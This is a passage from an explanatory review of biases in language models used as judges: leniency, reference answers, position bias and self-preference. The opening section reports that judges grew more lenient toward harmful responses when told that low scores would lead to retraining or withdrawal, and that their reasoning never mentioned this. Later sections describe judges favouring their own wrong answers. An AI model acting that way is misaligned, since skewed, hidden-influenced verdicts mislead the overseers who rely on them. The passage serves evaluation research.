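*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers the same and varied what the judge was told about the consequences of its scores. Three open-weight judges each labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts. The responses included good answers, refusals, subtly harmful or flawed answers, and overtly harmful ones. The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring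 models would be deployed to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make the judges stricter, since a wrong approval would then reach more people. On average, all three notices made them more lenient. The largest shift they highlight was in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, it labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after the deployment notice. The judges also labelled fewer good answers unsafe on HarmBench. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share fell from 10.0% to 7.3% under each notice, which fits a higher threshold for calling a response unsafe better than a loss of ability to tell harmful responses from good ones.

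The typical effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points, still towards leniency for every judge and every notice. The largest shift did not recur on the second benchmark, WildGuard, where the same deployment notice made the same judge slightly stricter on all four kinds of response.

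The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the judges to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. The experiment cannot test this because it compares prompts, not stages of training. It also lacks a notice of similar length and emphasis that mentions no consequences, such as one saying that the verdicts are for routine records. All three notices announced important context and described an official evaluation, and either feature could have changed the verdicts. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under the three notices, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal that a prompt has influenced it.

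### Failing to see an error, and seeing it but accepting

In all three studies, a wrong acceptance could mean that the judge failed to detect the error or that it detected the error and accepted the answer anyway. These are easier to tell apart when the judge returns a probability. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked judges how likely each short factual answer was to be correct, then changed only the cut-off for acceptance. At a cut-off of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong. At the strictest cut-off, 0.98, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it had given that answer a probability of 0.96. Moving the cut-off changed which answers were accepted, but not the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the same logic, a judge that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.96 has missed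 the error, while one that gives it 0.3 and still accepts it is lenient.

The same cut-off can be stricter on some topics than on others. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states, compared with between 54% and 92% for present-day states.

#### Supplying the right answer

Most judges return only a verdict, so finding out why one accepted a wrong answer takes an outside test, such as giving it a reference answer. If its wrong acceptances then disappear, it probably could not see the errors before; if they persist, leniency or careless comparison is more likely. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges struggle to grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, agreed better with human annotators when it had good references than the stronger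 GPT-4o did with references written by a model. In the 60-design comparison, every judge already had the verified answer, so not knowing the answer explains little of the over-acceptance there.

References can also complicate the test by moving the criterion. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked summaries of articles for errors. Adding a reference summary to the article raised the share of errors the judge caught from 84.4% to 93.1%, but it also raised the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. By the usual formulas, c rises from 0.26 to 1.00 and d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0. A single reference is a poor standard for this task because a good summary can contain facts that another good summary leaves out. Short answers can have the same problem, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges inherit any gaps in the references.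 Judges also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) traces some grading failures to the judge's own knowledge. The test is cleanest on questions with only one possible right answer.

#### Asking the judge to answer first

A second test is whether the judge can solve the problem itself. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and then grade weaker models' answers to the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. On average, each of the 11 judges accepted between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were right. Once the researchers controlled for whether the graded answer was right, solving a question and grading it well were only weakly related, with a correlation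 below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. These models are now old, but the result shows that a judge can accept wrong answers to questions it can solve.

That still doesn't make such a judge lenient, because it may never have used its ability. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge accepted 71.9% of a set of misleading wrong answers when told to check them, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The judge had the ability, but it is less clear why it hadn't used it. It may have been misled by the answer it was shown, or it may have been satisfied with one that looked plausible. Committing first guards against both, because the judge then has its own answer to compare with the one it is shown. The clearest sign of leniency is a judge that names a serious fault and approves the work anyway, as Anthropic's testing agent did.

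Having a judge answer the question before grading introduces its own bias. When Lin and colleagues gave judges their own answers as references, the correlation between solving and grading rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, though, this improved grading only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong will reject right ones, which can look like strictness.

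### Comparing models under several fixed prompts

Because wording can move the threshold this much, comparing two models under one prompt may reveal little about the models themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted more of the wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Terra with the base prompt (32 against 22) but fewer with the long prompt (18 against 22). Neither is simply the more lenient model, since the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. There is stronger evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash is lenient, because it accepted between 61 and 74 wrong answers depending on the prompt, while no other model accepted more than 43 under any of the three.

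To control for the effect of the prompt, evaluators should fix several prompts before collecting any verdicts, for example a minimal one, a detailed one and one with a reference answer. Every model then grades the same labelled answers under every prompt. Evaluators should report the error rates, d′ and c for each prompt, and the range across prompts. They should call one model more lenient than another only if the difference holds under every prompt. Without labels, varying the prompt would show only how stable the verdicts are.

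The control matters most when comparing stages of training. A base model may need worked examples to return a readable verdict, while the assistant trained from it can follow a plain instruction. If each gets the prompt that suits it, the difference in wording could shift the criterion by as much as 0.3, the difference between the base and long prompts, and the shift would look like an effect of training.

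## Swapping the order of two answers

Researchers can also change the order of two answers in the prompt without changing the model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made this a standard check in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions for comparing chatbots. The judges sometimes preferred an answer because of its position, so the researchers suggested asking about each pair twice and swapping the answers the second time. An answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This test exposes position bias well, but a judge can pass it perfectly and still accept almost every wrong answer.

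### Why leniency cancels

Suppose that a judge forms an impression of the quality of each answer, q_A and q_B, and that its leniency adds the same bonus L to both. If it has to choose one, only the difference matters:

(q_A + L) − (q_B + L) = q_A − q_B = Δ.

L disappears, however large it is. Signal detection theory gives the same result. A judge that picks the answer with more evidence for it will choose the right answer over the wrong one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and this formula does not include the criterion. Among the three invented judges that graded 200 answers, the lenient judge A and the strict judge B both have a d′ of 1.81, so each would choose correctly in about 90% of such pairs. Judge C, with a d′ of 0.52, would do so in 64%. A pairwise benchmark would therefore rate A and B equally, although A accepts three times as many wrong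 answers.

The bonus cancels only if both answers get the same amount. A judge that is lenient about faults adds its bonus mainly to the worse answer, which shrinks Δ and makes the judge look less capable.

### Separating preference from position

Let b be the advantage of being shown first, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A negative b means an advantage for the answer shown second. The probability that the judge chooses A is then

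σ(Δ + b) when A comes first, and σ(Δ − b) when A comes second,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

If the judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum gives Δ ≈ 0.49, and half their difference gives b ≈ 0.90. Without the position effect, the judge would choose A about 62% of the time. Testing only one order could not separate preference from position bias, because 80% fits a clear preference with no position bias (Δ = 1.39, b = 0) as well as two equal answers and a strong bias (Δ = 0, b = 1.39).

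In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this result for judges that may also declare a tie. (Their parameters for preference and position are half of Δ and b.) In their simulations, the estimate of position bias stayed wrong when the judge saw each pair in a single order, and settled on the correct value when it saw both orders.

Δ measures the judge's preference, which can differ from the difference in quality because it includes every bias that follows an answer when the order is swapped, such as self-preference or a preference for longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone. The median accuracy of five current judges fell from 97% to 30%, although the order of the answers hardly affected their verdicts. A swap test would have missed this drop entirely,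 though some of it may not be bias, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

### How leniency can still affect a comparison

Leniency can return if the judge is allowed to call a tie. A forced choice hides how often it would do so. Zhang and colleagues prove that a judge that picks A 60% of the time under a forced choice might never call a tie when allowed to, or might call one 90% of the time.

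A tie is still ambiguous, since both answers may be good or both bad. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave audio models pairs of speech recordings and asked which one followed an instruction better. In some pairs, neither recording stressed the word the instruction named, so the correct verdict was a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie on 19.3% of these pairs, and human listeners did on 76.0%. Naming a winner between two failures isn't necessarily lenient, because the judge may rate both as bad. Measuring leniency would require replacing "tie" in the prompt with two options, "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable". The share of pairs with two wrong answers that a judge calls "both acceptable" would then be a kind of false-accept rate.

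Leniency can also shrink the difference a judge perceives between two answers. If nearly every answer seems to deserve a nine or a ten, the order may decide the verdict. With b fixed at 0.90, reducing Δ from 2.0 to 0.4 raises the expected share of conflicting verdicts from 28% to 57%, which would make the lenient judge look more position-biased. A judge that could not detect the answers' faults would produce the same pattern, so frequent conflicting verdicts are only weak evidence of leniency.

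### How often verdicts flip, and in which direction

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a consistency test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easier set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the harder set one model wrote all six. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of the easier pairs and 25.0% of the harder ones. GPT-5-Chat gave conflicting verdicts on 14.3% and 43.6%. Human annotators conflicted on 14.5% and 33.2% of a sample, but a different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

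Feng and colleagues also had the judges score each answer separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts on 68.5% of the easier pairs but only 32.5% of the harder ones. Tied scores may explain part of the disagreement, as they did in *PersEvalBench*. That would be consistent with score compression.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports flip rates on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, changed 32.0% of its verdicts after a swap, compared with as few as 11.7% for the MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.96. A more accurate judge has a larger Δ between a good and a bad answer, so it would flip less often even with the same position effect b. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that better judges have a weaker position effect.

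*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on close pairs. The study used 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability and 200 student essays with human grades, and six small models compared the texts in both orders. The table gives results for three of the models. "Far apart" means the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in the human ratings, and "close" means the quarter with the smallest.

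| Judge and task | Flips, far apart | Flips, close | Flips in favour of the text shown first | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, readability | 4% | 34% | 97% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 16% | 38% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-14B, readability | 3% | 27% | 89% | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 6% | 23% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B, readability | 54% | 91% | 100% | 0.68 |
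| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 47% | 81% | 100% | 0.67 |

Flips concentrate in close pairs, as the formula predicts, because b can easily outweigh a small Δ. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral-3-14B favoured the text shown first when judging readability but the text shown second when judging essays, so a position effect measured on one task may have the wrong sign for another.

Zhang and colleagues had three models compare summaries. They found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the summary shown second, GPT-4o-mini moderately preferred it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no clear position effect. When a model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second position in 794 of 795 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 of 106 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

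These counts also give a quick estimate of b. If verdicts are independent random draws, the ratio of flips favouring the first position to flips favouring the second should be about e^(2b), whatever the value of Δ. For GPT-4o-mini, half the logarithm of 27/273 is −1.16, close to the −1.14 from the full model of Zhang and colleagues. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the quick estimate is −3.3 and the full model gives −4.7, but the quick estimate is based on only one flip towards the first position. At −4.7, a judge choosing between two equally good summaries would pick the second about 99% of the time.

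### Flips that happen by chance

A judge that samples its output may give different verdicts on the same prompt. The next table shows how large this effect can be if b is 0.90 and every verdict is an independent random draw. The repeat column averages over the two possible orders.

| Δ | Chooses A when A is first / second | Verdict changes after a swap | Verdict changes on a repeat | Difference |
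|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% / 29% | 59% | 41% | 18 points |
| 0.49 | 80% / 40% | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| 2 | 95% / 75% | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
| 4 | 99% / 96% | 5% | 5% | 0.1 points |

Most of the flips here would have happened without the swap. Real judges are usually less random than this, particularly at low temperature, but the raw flip rate still combines flips caused by the swap with random ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this problem. They ran two judges ten times and got almost the same overall flip rate each time, but that doesn't rule out random flips, because the average of thousands of coin tosses is also stable.

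A judge's verdict can change even when the same prompt is sent again in the same order. Subtracting the share of verdicts that change this way from the share that change after a swap gives an estimate of the effect of order. Lukassen and colleagues did this for 439 pairs of answers. They tested seven ordinary judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order.

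| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on a repeat | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Clef (typed decision model) | 14% | 0% | 14 points |
| Jev 1.13 (typed decision model) | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

Clef is built on Qwen3.8-27B, and the two have almost the same raw flip rate. Clef never changed a verdict on a repeat, so the swap accounts for all of its flips, but more than half of Qwen's could be chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the excess is too small to distinguish from zero. The five judges from 2026 all have an excess of 6 points or less, far below the two older ones, so position bias is now a minor problem for judges of this kind, at least on these pairs. It is still considerable in typed decision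 models, which are much cheaper and so may become common as judges.

The subtraction tends to understate the effect of order, because a chance flip can undo a flip that the swap caused. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and 20 because of a cue. About 26 verdicts then differ from the original, so subtracting the 10 chance changes gives an estimated effect of 16 instead of 20.

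Order can affect a judge's probability without changing its verdict. In the position test, on about a fifth of the pairs, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. Flips mostly affect uncertain verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test of Jev in which reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 given with a probability of at least 0.9.

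### Score options have an order too

Pointwise grading has no answers to swap, but the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each. The judge may favour a score because of its position in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open-weight models. They presented a five-point scale in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

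When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Most scales run from 1 to 5, which puts the top score last, so a judge like Gemma-3-27B would tend to give high scores and look lenient. If the scale ran from 5 to 1, it would look strict.

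Xu and colleagues separate the two tendencies by modeling the appeal of each score as the sum of three parts: how well it fits the answer, a general preference for that score (which they call a leniency prior), and a preference for its place in the list. If the top score always comes last, no amount of data can separate a preference for high scores from a preference for the last place. Judging a pair of answers in only one order creates the same problem, and varying the order solves it in both cases.

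Position bias also affects accept-or-reject grading. With only two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. If such a judge were undecided about a set of wrong answers, it would accept 59% of them with "correct" in its favoured position and 41% with "correct" in the other. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore rotate the options, because training could change which position a model favours, and with a fixed order that would look like a change in leniency.

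Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. If a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

### Randomising, averaging and discarding

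The three common ways to deal with position bias in pairs estimate different things. Suppose a judge sees many pairs like the one in the earlier example, where it chooses A with probability 0.80 in one order and 0.40 in the other. Without any position effect, A would win 62% of the time.

| Method | Calls per pair | Estimated win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair once, in a random order | 1 | 60% |
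| Judge both orders and average the probabilities, or count a flip as half a win | 2 | 60% |
| Judge both orders and average the log-odds | 2 | 62% |
| Judge both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts | 2 | 73% |

Randomising the order takes the least compute. It stops either side from benefiting overall, but any single verdict may still be due to position. It also pulls the win rate towards 50%, only slightly here, but the effect can be large. With a position effect as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's, A's win rate would be 50.5%, and a real preference would barely show.

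Averaging over both orders also pulls results towards 50%, but it gives a more reliable result for each pair and takes twice the computation. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, it changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly different from zero. Averaging the log-odds also removes the pull, but it requires probabilities, which most judges don't return. For score options, Xu and colleagues found that using three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

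Discarding conflicting pairs distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. In the example, the judge picks A in both orders 32% of the time and B in both orders 12% of the time, so A wins 73% of the remaining pairs. The position effect cancels exactly, but the log-odds are 2Δ instead of Δ, which exaggerates the judge's preference. This method also discards more than half of the pairs, mostly the close ones, so accuracy on the remaining pairs overstates the judge's accuracy on all pairs.

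The lost pairs matter little when ranking many texts, because close pairs contribute little to the ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed 78% of its readability verdicts after a swap and GPT-5.4-nano changed 22%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. But every flip matters when each verdict serves as a reward in training.

A study of leniency should keep the pairs whose verdicts change when the answers are swapped and report them separately, because the effects of compressed impressions would appear there. It should also have the judge grade each of the same answers on its own, with the order of the score options rotated.

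## Comparing a judge's own wrong answers with another model's

Self-preference needs its own test, because swapping the order of two answers does not reveal it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could, to some extent, tell their own output from that of people and other models. After fine-tuning, the models that recognised their own text more accurately also favoured it more, and the relationship was roughly linear.

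Later tests of self-recognition gave mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own. The models did little better than chance when they had to name the author from a list of ten. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they thought best. Some apparent self-recognition may therefore be a judgment of quality.

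Assistant training may also teach a model to recognise its own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across several tasks, while the base model did poorly. If so, training could increase self-preference and leniency at the same time, and testing each checkpoint only on its own answers would not separate the two effects.

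A simpler objection to the early findings is that the judges may have preferred their own answers because those answers were better. A strong model is usually right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addressed this objection with tasks that have verifiable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs checked by unit tests (MBPP+). Eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The analysis of bias used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

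Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. On MATH500, when the largest Qwen judge picked its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time, and the largest Llama judge was right about 95% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figures were between 81% and 89%.

These high percentages do not show that the judges were fair, because a judge whose own answer was right in 95% of the pairs would score 95% by always voting for itself. The rate of harmful self-preference is more informative because it covers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In those pairs, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. More capable judges tended to have higher rates, although they had fewer wrong answers.

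This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the judge got every question in this group wrong. If it calculated 7 when the right answer is 9, it will probably prefer a solution that reaches 7, whichever model wrote it.

### Subtracting gold judgments

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other models as the gold judgment, a stand-in for the truth. They took the share of pairs in which a judge preferred its own answer and subtracted the share in which the gold judgment did. In the logistic model from the previous section, with δ for the true difference in quality and b for the judge's bias towards its own answer, this difference is

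DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

A positive score means that the judge rates its own answers higher than the gold standard does. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, below the gold win rate of 54.5%, so it underrated them. Its rival, Llama-3.1-70B, gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%, so comparing only the two judges would wrongly suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

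The subtraction removes the effect of quality but not the effect of poor judgment. The highest score that Chen, Wang and colleagues highlight is 41.7 points, for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, whereas Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Judging by coin flip could produce a score like the small model's. The coin would pick that model's answers 50% of the time, so if they deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42.

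The same problem affects comparisons between stages of training. In one comparison, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.2. The base model may have favoured itself more, or it may just have been worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Replacing the author of the wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate poor judgment from self-preference. It starts with "illegitimate self-preference", the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than the alternative. This measure counts wrong verdicts whatever their cause, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%.

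To find the cause, they keep the judge, the question and the better answer, and replace the judge's own worse answer with one by another model that also lost to the same better answer. If s is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer, the quantity of interest is

Δs = s(the judge's own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer).

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.60, and for two other models' wrong answers to the same question with probabilities 0.50 and 0.58. The other models' average is 0.54, so only 0.06 of the 0.60 could be due to authorship. Roytburg and colleagues average these differences over all the questions and use a paired t-test to check whether the mean is above zero. They applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams, with 37,448 comparisons in total.

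The table shows some of their results. The third column follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, translation | 23.3% | 15.2% | +8.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
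| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MBPP+ | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On mathematics, Gemma-2-9B voted for its own wrong answers 41% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42% of the time, so the 41% rate is not clear evidence of self-preference. But on general instructions, it chose its own worse answers more than twice as often as other models' worse answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B voted almost exactly at chance. The result for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics is large but rests on only 20 wrong answers.

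The baseline also reverses the apparent effect of judge size. On general instructions, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but the difference between results on the judge's own worse answers and on another model's rose from −0.2 to +9.2 points. The smallest judge had looked biased because it judged badly, while the larger one judged much better but did favour its own answers.

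Asking a judge to reason before its verdict does not reliably remove this difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they applied the baseline. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's difference rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it.

#### The 89.6% figure

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main result differently in their abstract and introduction. In the abstract, they report that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the measured effect survives. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of the effect to the judge's uncertainty, which would mean that most of it disappears.

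The detailed results support the introduction. The baseline gives an average reduction of 89.6% over the 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out the two news-summary datasets, so about a tenth remains. Including those datasets raises the average to 93.5%.

The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge votes for other models' worse answers more often than its own. Capping these at 100% lowers the figure to 85%. On average, the judges voted for their own worse answers 39% of the time and for other models' worse answers 34% of the time, a difference of about 5 points. The differences vary widely, with 28 of the 54 significantly above zero and some above 20 points.

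### Equally wrong but not equally plausible

The baseline matches answers that lost to the same better answer, but one may have been nearly right and the other absurd. In the GPT-4 test, the replacement summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all much newer than GPT-4. They may have been better than GPT-4's summaries while still losing to the alternative. A judge with no bias against itself would then vote for them more often than for its own, so the −22.8 points are weak evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own work.

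Plausibility can also bias the comparison the other way. On a multiple-choice question, a judge that wrongly picks B will rate its own argument for B above another model's argument for C, even if C is also wrong. The difference would then come from which option the judge takes to be correct rather than from who wrote the argument.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three verifiable tasks, the difference was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges, it was zero or negative. This is the best evidence in the study that some judges favour their own text, because belief in the final answer cannot explain the difference. But these judges may still prefer their own reasoning because they find its content more convincing, not because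 they wrote it.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) matched answers by quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had two models score every answer from 0 to 10 and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. For each of 20 judges, they counted how often the judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear preference.

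The results went in both directions, which is evidence against a universal tendency for judges to favour their own answers. But the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so the answers in many pairs may not have been equal. The baseline also averages over all the other models' answers, so a judge that likes long answers and writes long ones would still appear to favour itself.

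### Errors in the labels

For Gemma-2-9B, the difference remains on the three tasks where other models supplied the labels and disappears on the three with an answer key or unit tests. Across all judges, 11 of the 14 differences on the three model-labeled tasks are significant, compared with 2 of 11 on MATH500. Self-preference may well be stronger when quality is a matter of taste, but faulty labels could also produce part of this pattern.

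Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the gold judgments with human choices on 100 pairs of answers and found agreement on 74. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Such disagreements may not cancel out in Roytburg and colleagues' test, which uses only the answers that the gold judgment marked as worse. If the gold judgment was wrong, a vote for the supposedly worse answer was correct.

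Labelling errors mostly cancel in the subtraction if they are equally common for the judge's own answers and the replacements. But if the judge writes better answers than the replacement models, more of its apparent losses may be labelling errors. Suppose an unbiased judge votes for the worse answer 20% of the time and the better one 80% of the time. If 26% of the labels are wrong for its own answers and 15% for the replacements, it will appear to vote for its own worse answers 35.6% of the time and for worse replacements 29% of the time. Wrong labels alone would then create a difference of 6.6 points, comparable to several of the surviving results. They could hardly explain Gemma-2-9B's 22.9 points on general instructions unless the error rates differed much more.

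### Shared style

The subtraction can also remove real self-preference. If a judge favours text that resembles its own and the replacement has a similar style, both answers get the same advantage, which the subtraction cancels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without replacements from the judge's own model family, and the results hardly changed. Favouritism within a family is therefore not an important problem for the baseline, but models from different companies can also write alike.

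Style seems to matter. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same engaging style, the DBG score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting could also have changed how easy the answers were to tell apart, so lost familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had different judges rank the same answers, rather than replacing the answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

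Recognizing a name cannot explain this, and when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer on 200 of the questions, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to features such as style, formatting or reasoning conventions. The result contradicts Roytburg and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because the matched baseline might subtract a preference for a familiar style. The effect could also reflect different standards. A model that values completeness will tend to write complete answers and rank them highly, and without a finished review by physicians, nobody knows whether it overrates them or the other judges underrate them.

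Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences written in advance, so the judges saw no text by any of the models. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings, self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero. The result fits the view that self-preference depends on style, though choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions.

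### Separating self-preference from leniency

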